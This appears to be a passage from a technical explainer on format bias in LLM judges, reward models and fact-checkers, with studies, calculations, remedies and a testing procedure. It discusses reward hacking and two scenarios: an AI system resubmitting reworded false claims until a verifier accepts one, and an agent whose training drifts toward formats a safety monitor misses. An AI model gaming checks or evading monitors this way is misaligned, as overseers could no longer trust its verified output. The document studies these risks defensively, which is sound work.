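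### Why more data helps only with random formats

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Averaging over many answers shrinks the noise, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Averaging removes the bias from a comparison only if the bias helps both models equally. Suppose the two models are equally good and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. The table shows the average lead model A would have over model B, with a 95% margin of error.

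| Answers per model | Both mix formats at random | Only A uses Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 ± 0.6 | 0.5 ± 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 0 ± 0.06 | 0.5 ± 0.06 |

With 100 answers, A's false lead could pass for chance. With 10,000, it looks like a solid result.

When a system selects formats because they score well, the bias in their scores grows as selection continues. Longer training or more candidate answers can therefore make the scores less trustworthy.

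### Rankings of different models

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, reanalyzed GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench to separate the models' ability from the judge's preferences. In simplified form, their model of a pairwise verdict is:

P(A beats B) = σ(ability of A − ability of B + position effect + affinity for A − affinity for B + β × length difference)

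Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. Affinity is the judge's preference for models from its own provider, and β measures its preference for longer answers.

The estimated effect of length, β, is 0.163, with a 95% interval from 0.058 to 0.268. All else equal, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 54% of the time. This estimate does not measure the effect of layout, although lists and headings often make an answer longer.

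Correcting for these effects reversed the order of about one pair of models in ten (Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.80). Katoch and colleagues argue that more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't remove the distortion, because the judge would keep favoring the same models. Even the position of an answer can have this effect. Claude-v1's answers appeared second far more often than first, and Llama-13b's did the opposite, so a judge that prefers one position helps one of these models and hurts the other.

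The argument is convincing, but the estimates are less so. Models from the judge's own provider moved up after the correction, although removing favoritism should have moved them down. The printed interval for position bias also includes zero, though it may be missing a minus sign. The tau of 0.80 shows that the correction changes the ranking, but not that it makes the ranking more accurate.

In a smaller, direct test of format, Zhang and colleagues' *From Lists to Emojis* ranked eight models with an ordinary reward model and again with one trained to ignore bold type and lists. All four Llama models ranked lower with the second reward model, and the other four, which were Claude models and systems based on GPT-4, ranked higher. Nine of the 28 pairs of models changed order. The two reward models may also have differed in other ways, so format may not explain every change.

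### Measuring social bias in messy text

Random changes to a text can still distort a measurement if they push most verdicts in the same direction. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that measure social bias. One question in the study describes two employees on a double shift, one of whom was exhausted by noon, and asks who lacked stamina. A model might pick one of the two or decline to choose, and the judge decides which person, if either, the answer supports.

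The researchers added typos and other noise to 3,822 answers and compared each judge's verdicts with its own verdicts on the clean text. These are the results when typos affected a little over a quarter of the words:

| Judge | Verdicts changed | From neither person to one of them | From one person to neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.7% | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.0% | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.2% | 31 | 9 |
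| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 30 | 24 |

On clean text, Llama judged that 44.8% of the answers supported one person. Typos raised that share to about 51%, and collecting more answers with typos would not remove the error. For GPT-5.4, the share rose by less than 0.2 percentage points. Some of GPT-5.4's verdict changes may be due to chance, since frontier models often change 1% or more of their verdicts when given the same prompt again.

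The researchers call the added verdicts fabricated bias, but they did not check whether the person chosen matched the stereotype or whether the verdicts on clean text were right. Typos change spelling, not format. Removing punctuation and capitals is closer to a layout change, and it changed 4.3% of Llama's verdicts and 0.7% of Gemma's.

Someone who used a weak judge to compare forum posts with edited articles might find more bias in the posts partly because they contain more typos. Noise within each post would be random, but the amount would differ systematically between the two groups.

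### How a small bias in the data spreads through training

Zhang and colleagues followed a preference for formatting from a reward model's training data to the answers of the language models it helped train.

They removed the examples that contained bold type or lists from an existing set of paired answers. They then added a few artificial pairs whose answers differed only in formatting, and labeled the formatted answer as better. The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred formatted answers in 200 test pairs.

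| Artificial pairs added | Preference for lists | Preference for bold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The largest addition was at most about 500 pairs. That was enough, probably because only the formatting could explain their labels and the researchers had removed any examples that showed the opposite pattern. In ordinary data, good and bad answers both contain lists, so 500 such pairs would probably have less effect.

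Zhang and colleagues then used the reward models in two ways. The first was best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers to a question and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. As n rose from 1 to 256, the share of chosen answers with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. These increases are modest. If each answer had an independent 57% chance of containing a list, and the reward model always picked an answer with a list when there was one, almost every answer chosen from 256 would have contained a list. Other qualities evidently still affected the scores, or answers to the same question tended to share a format.

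Preference training changes the language model itself. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model wrote five answers to each question, and the reward model identified the best (w) and the worst (l). Training then minimized this loss:

−log σ(η log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − η log[π(l)/π₀(l)])

Here π is the model's current probability of giving an answer, π₀ is its probability before training, and η controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. The loss falls as the best answer becomes more likely relative to the worst. If the best answer usually has more bold type, the model learns to use more of it.

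Offline DPO does this once, with answers from the original model. Iterative DPO repeats it with new answers from the updated model, so a habit learned in one round can grow in the next. Another method, PPO, updates the model as it writes answers, using the reward model's scores.

| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
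| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |

The reward model for these runs was trained on both kinds of artificial pairs, 0.7% for bold and 1.4% for lists, so about 2% of its data was biased, not under 1%. These pairs may explain only part of the increase. Another team trained the same starting model with iterative DPO and an ordinary reward model, and the resulting model used bold in 41.5% of its answers. Apparently, ordinary preference data can also produce a strong formatting habit.

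A model's habit of using bold type can grow even while the model improves. After iterative DPO, the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 76.9 to 80.5. A developer who watched only that score would have no reason to suspect that the reward model was also encouraging bold type.

### Do current reward models still have this problem?

Reward models released since then still make many mistakes when the worse answer looks better. RM-Bench, a common test, presents answers in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed in Markdown. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, the correct answer has the more elaborate style in the easy pairs and the less elaborate one in the hard pairs. *SteerRM* reports that six reward models based on Llama 3.1 chose correctly in 84% to 92% of easy pairs, 73% to 76% of pairs with matching styles, and only 34% to 54% of hard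 pairs. Length accounts for part of this gap, because only one of the three kinds of hard pair differs in Markdown alone.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on Chatbot Arena cases where people preferred the shorter answer and that answer had no more formatting than the other. The models agreed with people in 20% to 51% of these cases, averaging 33%, while guessing would give 50%. But because the test used only these cases, even a model that shared people's usual taste for longer, more formatted answers would do badly.

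They also used one of these reward models to train Qwen3-4B. Its average answer grew from 274 to 331 words, but a separate judge's quality rating rose only from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10.

The direction of a bias can change from one generation of reward models to the next. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that an older reward model favored long-winded solutions to math problems, but several newer ones penalized them. The newer models sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data meant to remove the preference for length.

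Training can also shift from one weakness in the reward to another. In an experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), a length penalty made a model's answers shorter but more overconfident, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

A model doesn't always find the format that its judge rewards. Wang and colleagues added a bonus for a particular output structure to a judge's score. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus when training on general instructions but not on medical questions. The researchers suggest that the structure was too rare in medical answers for the model to discover in the time available. The structure was also hard to produce, and the model succeeded only 66% of the time when directly asked for it.

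Where the model exploited the bonus, its score on a separate test of following instructions fell from 31.7 before training to 27.3. The same training without the bonus raised the score to 33.3, so exploiting the format bonus appears to have made the model worse at following instructions.

A model trained against a stronger judge has fewer judging errors to exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained models on medical questions with judges that checked answers against a list of criteria. Three frontier models then reviewed the criteria that each judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share that all three reviewers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Most of these errors concerned content, such as accepting an answer that met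 only half of a criterion, so the experiment doesn't show how much a stronger judge reduces format bias.

### Trying five versions of a claim

Selection can happen without any training. Suppose an AI system has to get its claims past a fact-checker, and it may rewrite a rejected claim and submit it again. It could try a sentence, a list, a triple, a table row and a line of code. If a false claim has a 5% chance of passing in each format and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is:

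1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%

If the fact-checker makes its mistakes on the same claims in every format, the chance stays at 5%, because a false claim rejected in one format is rejected in all of them. Real cases probably lie between these figures, since some false claims are harder to detect than others in any format. Suppose 3% of false claims pass in every format, and each of the rest has an independent chance of about 2.1% of passing in each format. Any single format still passes 5% of false claims, but 12.6% get through in at least one of the five.

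Format may not be responsible for all of the increase. If the fact-checker's errors are random, submitting the same sentence five times also gives a false claim a 22.6% chance of passing at least once. An experimenter would therefore need to compare five formats with five identical submissions.

If an agent is told to revise its report until the fact-checker approves it, the agent will select for whatever gets approved, including claims the fact-checker approves by mistake. This doesn't require any intent to deceive.

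### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

Some verdicts are usually correct even when formatting favors the wrong response. The safety part of RM-Bench tests whether a reward model prefers the right response to requests that a model should refuse or answer. Three of the six reward models in *SteerRM* scored between 94.7% and 96.5% on it, averaged over easy, normal and hard pairs. Even with perfect scores on the easy and normal pairs, they must have been right on at least 84% of the hard ones. Formatting probably matters little here because the content of a refusal is so different from that of a harmful answer. Verdicts on borderline cases may be less stable, since even a random string changed many verdicts on one safety dataset.

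Ordinary rewording also barely changed accuracy when fact-checkers judged scientific claims. But verdict flips that cancel out in the average can still matter when the system being checked chooses its own wording.

Replacing the judge with a person wouldn't remove the influence of presentation either. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Zhang and colleagues examined, 38.8% of the winning answers contained lists, compared with 31.7% of the losing ones, though the answers also differed in content. An AI judge allows more selection for answers that suit its preferences, because a training run can test those preferences many thousands of times, which no human reviewer could match.

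### Which uses are most exposed?

These ratings are a judgment based on the evidence so far, because no study has compared all of these uses directly.

| Use | Exposure to format effects | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model on a judge's scores for open-ended answers | High | Training reinforces any format that raises the score |
| Letting a system resubmit work until a verifier accepts it | High | One wrong acceptance is enough |
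| Ranking models that format their answers differently | High if the judge scores overall quality | The same models benefit every time |
| Measuring how common a problem is in messy text | High with weak judges, low with strong ones | Errors can mostly go in one direction |
| Comparing two versions of a model that write in the same format | Low | Both get the same advantage |
| Checking a final answer against a reference solution | Low | The judge has specific content to match |
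| Running tests or checking a formal proof | Very low | Layout doesn't affect the result, although someone must still check that the test or formal statement matches the original claim |

A monitor that reads an AI agent's actions and flags suspicious ones becomes more exposed to format dependence if the developer starts using its flags to train the agent. Formats that avoid flags will then become more common, whether or not the behavior behind them has changed. When the flags only go to human reviewers, nothing in particular pushes the agent towards formats the monitor misses.

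## How can a verifier be made less dependent on format?

A developer can reduce the effect of format before the verifier reads the content, while it reaches a verdict, or after the verdict. They can also compare several verdicts. No published remedy removes the effect entirely, and researchers have tested some only on other biases, such as a preference for long answers.

### Converting everything to one format

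The most direct remedy is to have a program or model convert all content into one fixed format, called a canonical form, before the verifier sees it. A developer comparing chatbots could delete the Markdown from every answer. A fact-checking team could turn every triple and table row into a sentence. If all versions of a rejected claim become the same sentence, nobody can get the claim accepted just by changing its format.

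Soumik recommends this in *Judging the Judges* for anyone who ranks models with an LLM judge, but did not test it, so the size of the gain is unknown. The risk is that the conversion changes the claim. Let m be the verifier's error rate on the original mix of formats and c its error rate on correctly converted content. If the conversion changes the meaning of a share k of the items, and the verifier gets a share w of those wrong, the new error rate is:

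(1 − k)c + kw

This is lower than m only if:

m − c > k(w − c)

The left side is the share of errors that conversion removes, and the right side is the share it introduces. Suppose k is 8%, as with the simple prompt in *OMNIA*, and c is 10%. If the verifier gets every altered claim wrong, conversion adds 7.2 percentage points of error, so it helps only if the original error rate was above 17.2%. A verifier could easily get most altered claims wrong if the converter corrects false claims, as the model in *OMNIA* apparently did.

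Deleting Markdown symbols with a script takes almost no effort and rarely changes the meaning. Converting a chart into a table is much riskier, because a model has to read the chart and may misread it the same way the verifier would. Using the original numbers is safer if they are available.

Converting every claim to the same format makes verdicts consistent but doesn't make them correct, so the team should choose the format in which the verifier is most accurate. The converted claims will still differ in wording. If a user asked for a table, the verifier has to see the original table to assess whether the answer followed the request.

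### Step-by-step reasoning, rubrics and order swapping

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge. They include a plain prompt, a rubric with five criteria, step-by-step reasoning, and judging each pair in both orders, with a tie if the verdicts disagree. A combined version uses the rubric, reasoning and both orders. The table shows agreement with people on 400 MT-Bench pairs and the signed bias towards Markdown on matched answers.

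| Method | Claude Sonnet 4: agreement | Markdown bias | Gemini 2.5 Pro: agreement | Markdown bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 58.0% | +0.68 | 66.0% | +0.76 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 65.2% | +0.49 | 66.2% | +0.60 |
| Combined | 69.5% | +0.73 | 65.5% | +0.74 |

Step-by-step reasoning reduced both judges' bias, although most of it remained. The combined method raised Claude's agreement with people by 11.5 points, but Claude's Markdown bias also rose slightly. Choosing between the methods by agreement alone would therefore have favored one that did not reduce Markdown bias.

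Having the verifier reason takes one call with a longer reply. It can also make another bias worse. With reasoning, GPT-4o's preference for longer answers rose from −0.04 to +0.26.

Swapping the order of the answers changed the Markdown bias by at most 0.06, which makes sense because the same answer has the Markdown in both orders. Swapping also doubles the number of calls and can discard correct verdicts. On LLMBar, where the worse answer in each pair is superficially appealing, it lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 by 6.5 to 11.1 points, because pairs with a clear winner became ties.

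The rubric alone raised agreement on MT-Bench by at most 2.2 points. One possible reason is that a judge scoring five criteria in one reply can let good formatting raise its accuracy score. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarizes Google's advice to have a separate evaluator score each criterion. This is a sensible precaution against this halo effect, but it requires one call per criterion, and the article gives no measurement of the gain.

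### Asking the judge to check its own verdict

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of telling a judge about a bias. The first is a warning in the prompt, before the judge starts. In the second, which the paper calls self-debiasing, the judge gives a verdict, analyzes whether the bias influenced it, and then decides again.

Their formatting test uses 500 pairs of answers to mathematics problems. An LLM put the wrong answers into professional formatting, with equations, step headings and labels, and left the right ones in plain text. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer. The external critic is a smaller model that other researchers trained to detect four different biases.

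| Judge | Standard prompt | Warning | External critic | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% | 98.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 91.2% | 90.8% | 88.6% | 95.6% |

Self-debiasing reduced Gemma's errors from 44 to 22 and Claude's from 12 to 8. With the warnings, each of the three judges got two to four fewer answers right, which could be chance. The external critic did even worse, presumably because its training did not cover formatting.

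It is unclear how much of the improvement has to do with formatting. Yin and colleagues report accuracy only on the altered pairs, and a judge that rechecks a mathematics problem may also catch its own arithmetic mistakes. Running the same pairs with both answers in plain text would separate the two effects. The gain may also depend on telling the judge which bias to look for. When the researchers asked Claude to look for any systematic bias, without mentioning formatting, its accuracy was 97.4%, no better than with the standard prompt.

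Self-debiasing fails when the judge identifies the problem but keeps its verdict. In a test with fabricated citations, self-debiasing corrected 28 of Claude's 106 initially wrong verdicts, while a warning corrected 62. Typically, the judge identified the citation as fake but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased. Self-debiasing also requires extra model passes for every verdict.

A different model can review the verifier's reasoning and then give the final verdict, as in Wang, Lou and colleagues' *Chain-of-Models* (2026). GPT-4o was the best reviewer for three of the four biases tested, and GLM-5 was best for the other. Kimi-K2.5 resisted several biases well by itself but was poor at correcting another model's biased reasoning. Format was not among the four biases, so a team would have to test which model reviews format bias best.

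### Judges written as programs

A judge can also be an ordinary program, whose treatment of formatting anyone can read. Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, built a system of this kind called PAJAMA:

1. An LLM writes 80 Python functions, each of which scores an answer on something a program can measure, such as whether it stays on topic.
2. Each function scores both answers and votes for the higher one, or abstains if the difference is too small.
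3. The system keeps the functions that did best on 500 examples with known preferences, and weights their votes by estimated accuracy.
4. If the functions are too uncertain, an LLM judge can decide.

Without the LLM judge, the programs agreed with the known preferences 78.1% of the time, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning. They are cheap to run, and writing the 80 functions cost about $7, while having GPT-4 label 20,000 pairs would cost about $364.

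When the researchers added formatting features such as Markdown and emojis to one of two equally good answers, 23.1% of the verdicts from PAJAMA's programs changed, a higher share than for any of the nine small and mid-sized LLM judges they tested. Some functions awarded points for numbered lists, bullets and headers. After a coding agent removed those bonuses, the share of changed verdicts fell to 13.7%.

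The edit made the verdicts steadier, but the formatted answer then won 53.3% of the time, up from 48.9%. Huang and colleagues count this as a deterioration. However, a judge with no preference would choose the formatted answer about half the time, so both figures are close to neutral, and the edit did not make the verdicts clearly fairer.

Programs like these are poorly suited to fact-checking, because a function that measures coherence or length can't determine whether the clinic treated 120 patients or 102.

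### Adjusting the verdict afterwards

A developer who knows how much a format shifts a judge's verdicts can subtract the shift. The HUB-J researchers do this in *Auditing the Judge* with a regression that estimates the effect of each biasing feature and removes it from the verdict. According to the abstract, the correction consistently reduces the number of verdicts that bias reverses.

A simple adjustment subtracts a format's average effect from the judge's log-odds. Suppose a judge gives an answer written as a list a 62% chance of being the better of two. The log-odds are log(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. If lists add 0.5 to the log-odds on average, subtracting that lowers the chance to about 50%, roughly a tie.

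Correcting for a verifier's average format bias needs no retraining, but the correction can be wrong for every individual case. For example, subtracting GPT-4o's small average bias towards Markdown would leave most of its preference for Markdown in factual answers and strengthen its preference for prose in creative writing.

Human labels can make a correction for a verifier's bias much more accurate. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore, reports on judges that checked feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. A regression that used human labels for five sets of feedback reduced the largest error from 17.6% to 1.2%, though the labeling took about 200 hours. The errors were in judging whether the feedback was valid, so it isn't clear that format bias would be as easy to correct.

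### Calibrating the judge across groups

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) also uses human labels, but can correct different kinds of comparison differently. Its method, CaLLM, starts with the judge's confidence that people will prefer the first answer. A second model turns both answers into lists of numbers, and an algorithm searches these for groups of comparisons where the judge is consistently overconfident or underconfident. It then adjusts the judge's confidence for comparisons in those groups.

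If Y is 1 when people prefer the first answer and 0 otherwise, the bias in a group g is:

bias(g) = the largest value, over all confidence bands, of |average of (Y − f)|

For example, if a judge is 80% confident in the Markdown answer across a set of comparisons, but people choose that answer only 60% of the time, its bias on that set is 0.2. The judge is calibrated for that group when its confidence matches the human rate in every confidence band.

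The researchers prove a limit on the bias that remains. If a developer tells the algorithm which comparisons belong to the group, for instance those where only one answer has Markdown, then:

bias(g) ≤ the largest value, over all bands, of α × τ(g) / P(group and band)

Here α is the calibration error the algorithm allows, and τ(g) is the square root of the average of f(1 − f) over all comparisons, counting those outside the group as zero. P is the share of all comparisons that are in both the group and the band.

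The guarantee is weak for rare groups because P is small. Suppose α is 0.02, the judge's confidence is always near 50%, and half the group falls in each of two bands. The limit is then about 4.5 percentage points for a group that makes up 20% of comparisons and about 14 points for one that makes up 2%.

If nobody names the group, the limit on the bias has extra terms. These terms are small if the numbers describing the answers capture either the judge's error or which comparisons are in the group. If the numbers capture neither, a large bias can remain. A program can easily detect Markdown, so a developer worried about it has little reason not to name it.

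On five sets of human preferences, CaLLM reduced the median error for position by about 64%, for length by 60% and for the judge's own model family by 46%. Accuracy rose by about 4.6 points on average. The gains were largest on the biggest datasets, which had tens of thousands of comparisons, and naming the groups reduced the errors further. The main experiments did not include format.

The guarantee applies to comparisons like those in the labeled data. If a developer trains a model on the corrected scores, the model's answers will change and may no longer resemble that data. CaLLM also calibrates the judge to people's preferences, so if people choose a false answer because it has neat headings, the judge will learn to predict that choice. Calibrating a fact-checker would instead require labels for whether the answers are true.

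In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) measure how much reformatting moves a judge's scores, pull all the scores towards the center, and add random noise. This guarantees that reformatting will move the scores by more than a chosen amount only with a small, known probability. The new scores correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

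The guarantee covers only the batch of answers and the kinds of rewrite used in the measurement. Pulling scores together also shrinks real differences. If Markdown adds half a point and a better answer adds one point, halving every score difference still leaves the effect of Markdown half as large as the real improvement. The method discourages people from reading too much into small gaps, but it doesn't separate quality from formatting.

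### Checking several formats and reviewing disagreements

A verifier can also check a claim in two formats and send it to a person if the verdicts differ. This does not catch mistakes that the verifier makes in both formats.

Suppose a verifier with two possible verdicts checks each claim in two formats, and a person reviews the claims on which the verdicts disagree. The verifier errs on 10% of claims in each format. If it errs in both formats on the same 7% of claims, it errs in only one format on another 6%, which the person reviews. The error rate among the remaining 94% is 7.4%. If the errors are independent, the verifier errs in both formats on only 1% of claims. The person then reviews 18%, and the error rate among the rest is 1.2%.

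More generally, if each format has error rate e and the errors have correlation ρ, the share of claims that both get wrong is e² + ρe(1 − e). With e at 10%:

| Correlation of errors | Wrong in both formats | Sent to a person | Error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 1.2% |
| 0.67 | 7% | 6% | 7.4% |
| 0.95 | 9.6% | 0.9% | 9.6% |

Reviewing disagreements is an efficient use of people's time at any of these correlations. When the two verdicts differ, one must be wrong, so each format is wrong in half of the reviewed cases, compared with one in ten if the claims are chosen at random. But when the correlation is high, most errors never reach the reviewer, because both formats tend to get the same claims wrong.

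In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured the correlation between errors in juries, where the same judge votes several times on the same prompt. On LLMBar, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Errors in different formats are probably less correlated than errors on identical prompts, but the jury figures suggest that treating them as independent would be a serious mistake.

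Extra votes therefore added little. Predictions that assumed independent errors missed the actual LLMBar results by a median of 7.8 points, while predictions that allowed for correlation missed by 0.8. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, but this example is weaker evidence and slightly misleading. Majority voting with independent errors makes a judge worse if it is usually wrong, so three votes should have given about 44%.

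Using a larger judge helped much more in that case. Replacing the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the 4-billion-parameter one raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. But three successive upgrades of the MiniMax model brought no reliable improvement on any of the four datasets.

Mixing different models doesn't guarantee independent errors either. Yang and colleagues found that mixed juries also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge juries scored 89.61%, just 0.06 points above the best single judge, and letting judges debate lowered accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 83 cases in which a model called Jev was confidently wrong. The median verdict of three higher-tier LLMs matched Jev's answer in 82 of them. Some of the labels may have been wrong, but that is unlikely to explain all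 82.

Agreement is weak grounds for skipping review. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) had models answer a set of difficult science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model and the questions were unusually hard, but a team could face the same problem with claims near the limit of its verifier's ability.

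If the judges are mostly too lenient, rejecting an item when only a minority of them object can work better than a majority vote. In the AICET test, majority voting among 14 judges reduced the largest error only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting any feedback that at least four judges considered invalid reduced it to 2.8%. With strict judges, the same rule would reject too much good work.

### Testing a verifier before using it

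A verifier that ignores its input is unaffected by format, so a team also has to check that the verifier's verdicts change when the facts do. For example, Huang and colleagues compared PAJAMA with judges including OLMo-2 13B. Formatting changed only 1.8% of OLMo-2 13B's verdicts, the lowest rate of all. But swapping the order of the two answers changed 93.5% of them, so it was nearly always choosing by position.

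A team could use this procedure, adapting the numbers to its own needs:

1. Decide in advance what results would rule the verifier out. The limits should be strictest if its verdicts will train a model or if a system can resubmit rejected work.
2. Collect about 400 claims like those the verifier will see, and have people determine the correct verdicts. Include plenty of false claims. If 95% are true, a verifier that accepts everything is 95% accurate. Google recommends measures that correct for chance agreement, which would give that verifier a score of zero.
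3. Write each claim in every format the verifier will receive, and have someone confirm that the meaning is the same.
4. Run every version at least twice with the same settings and reply format, and count unreadable replies separately. Compare the disagreement between formats with the disagreement between repeats, which can be large: in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges were only 86% consistent with themselves at a high randomness setting. With 400 claims, a flip rate near 10% has a margin of error of about 3 points.
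5. Change one fact in each version so that the correct verdict changes. For the clinic, this could mean replacing 120 with 102, or 2024 with 2019 if the evidence gives a different figure for that year. Report how often the verifier notices in each format, since it may catch the wrong number in a sentence but miss it in a table. The Judge Reliability Harness can generate some changes of this kind automatically.
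6. Count how many false claims pass at least once when submitted in all the formats, and how many pass with the same number of submissions in one format.
7. If the results are poor, choose a remedy using half of the claims and test it on the other half. Repeat the changed-fact test as well, because a remedy that makes verdicts steadier could also make the verifier less sensitive to errors.
8. Once the verifier is in use, have people check a random sample of the claims on which its verdicts agree across formats. Checking 300 would measure an error rate of 7.4% to within about 3 points. Repeat the full procedure whenever the model, the prompt or the program that reads the replies changes.
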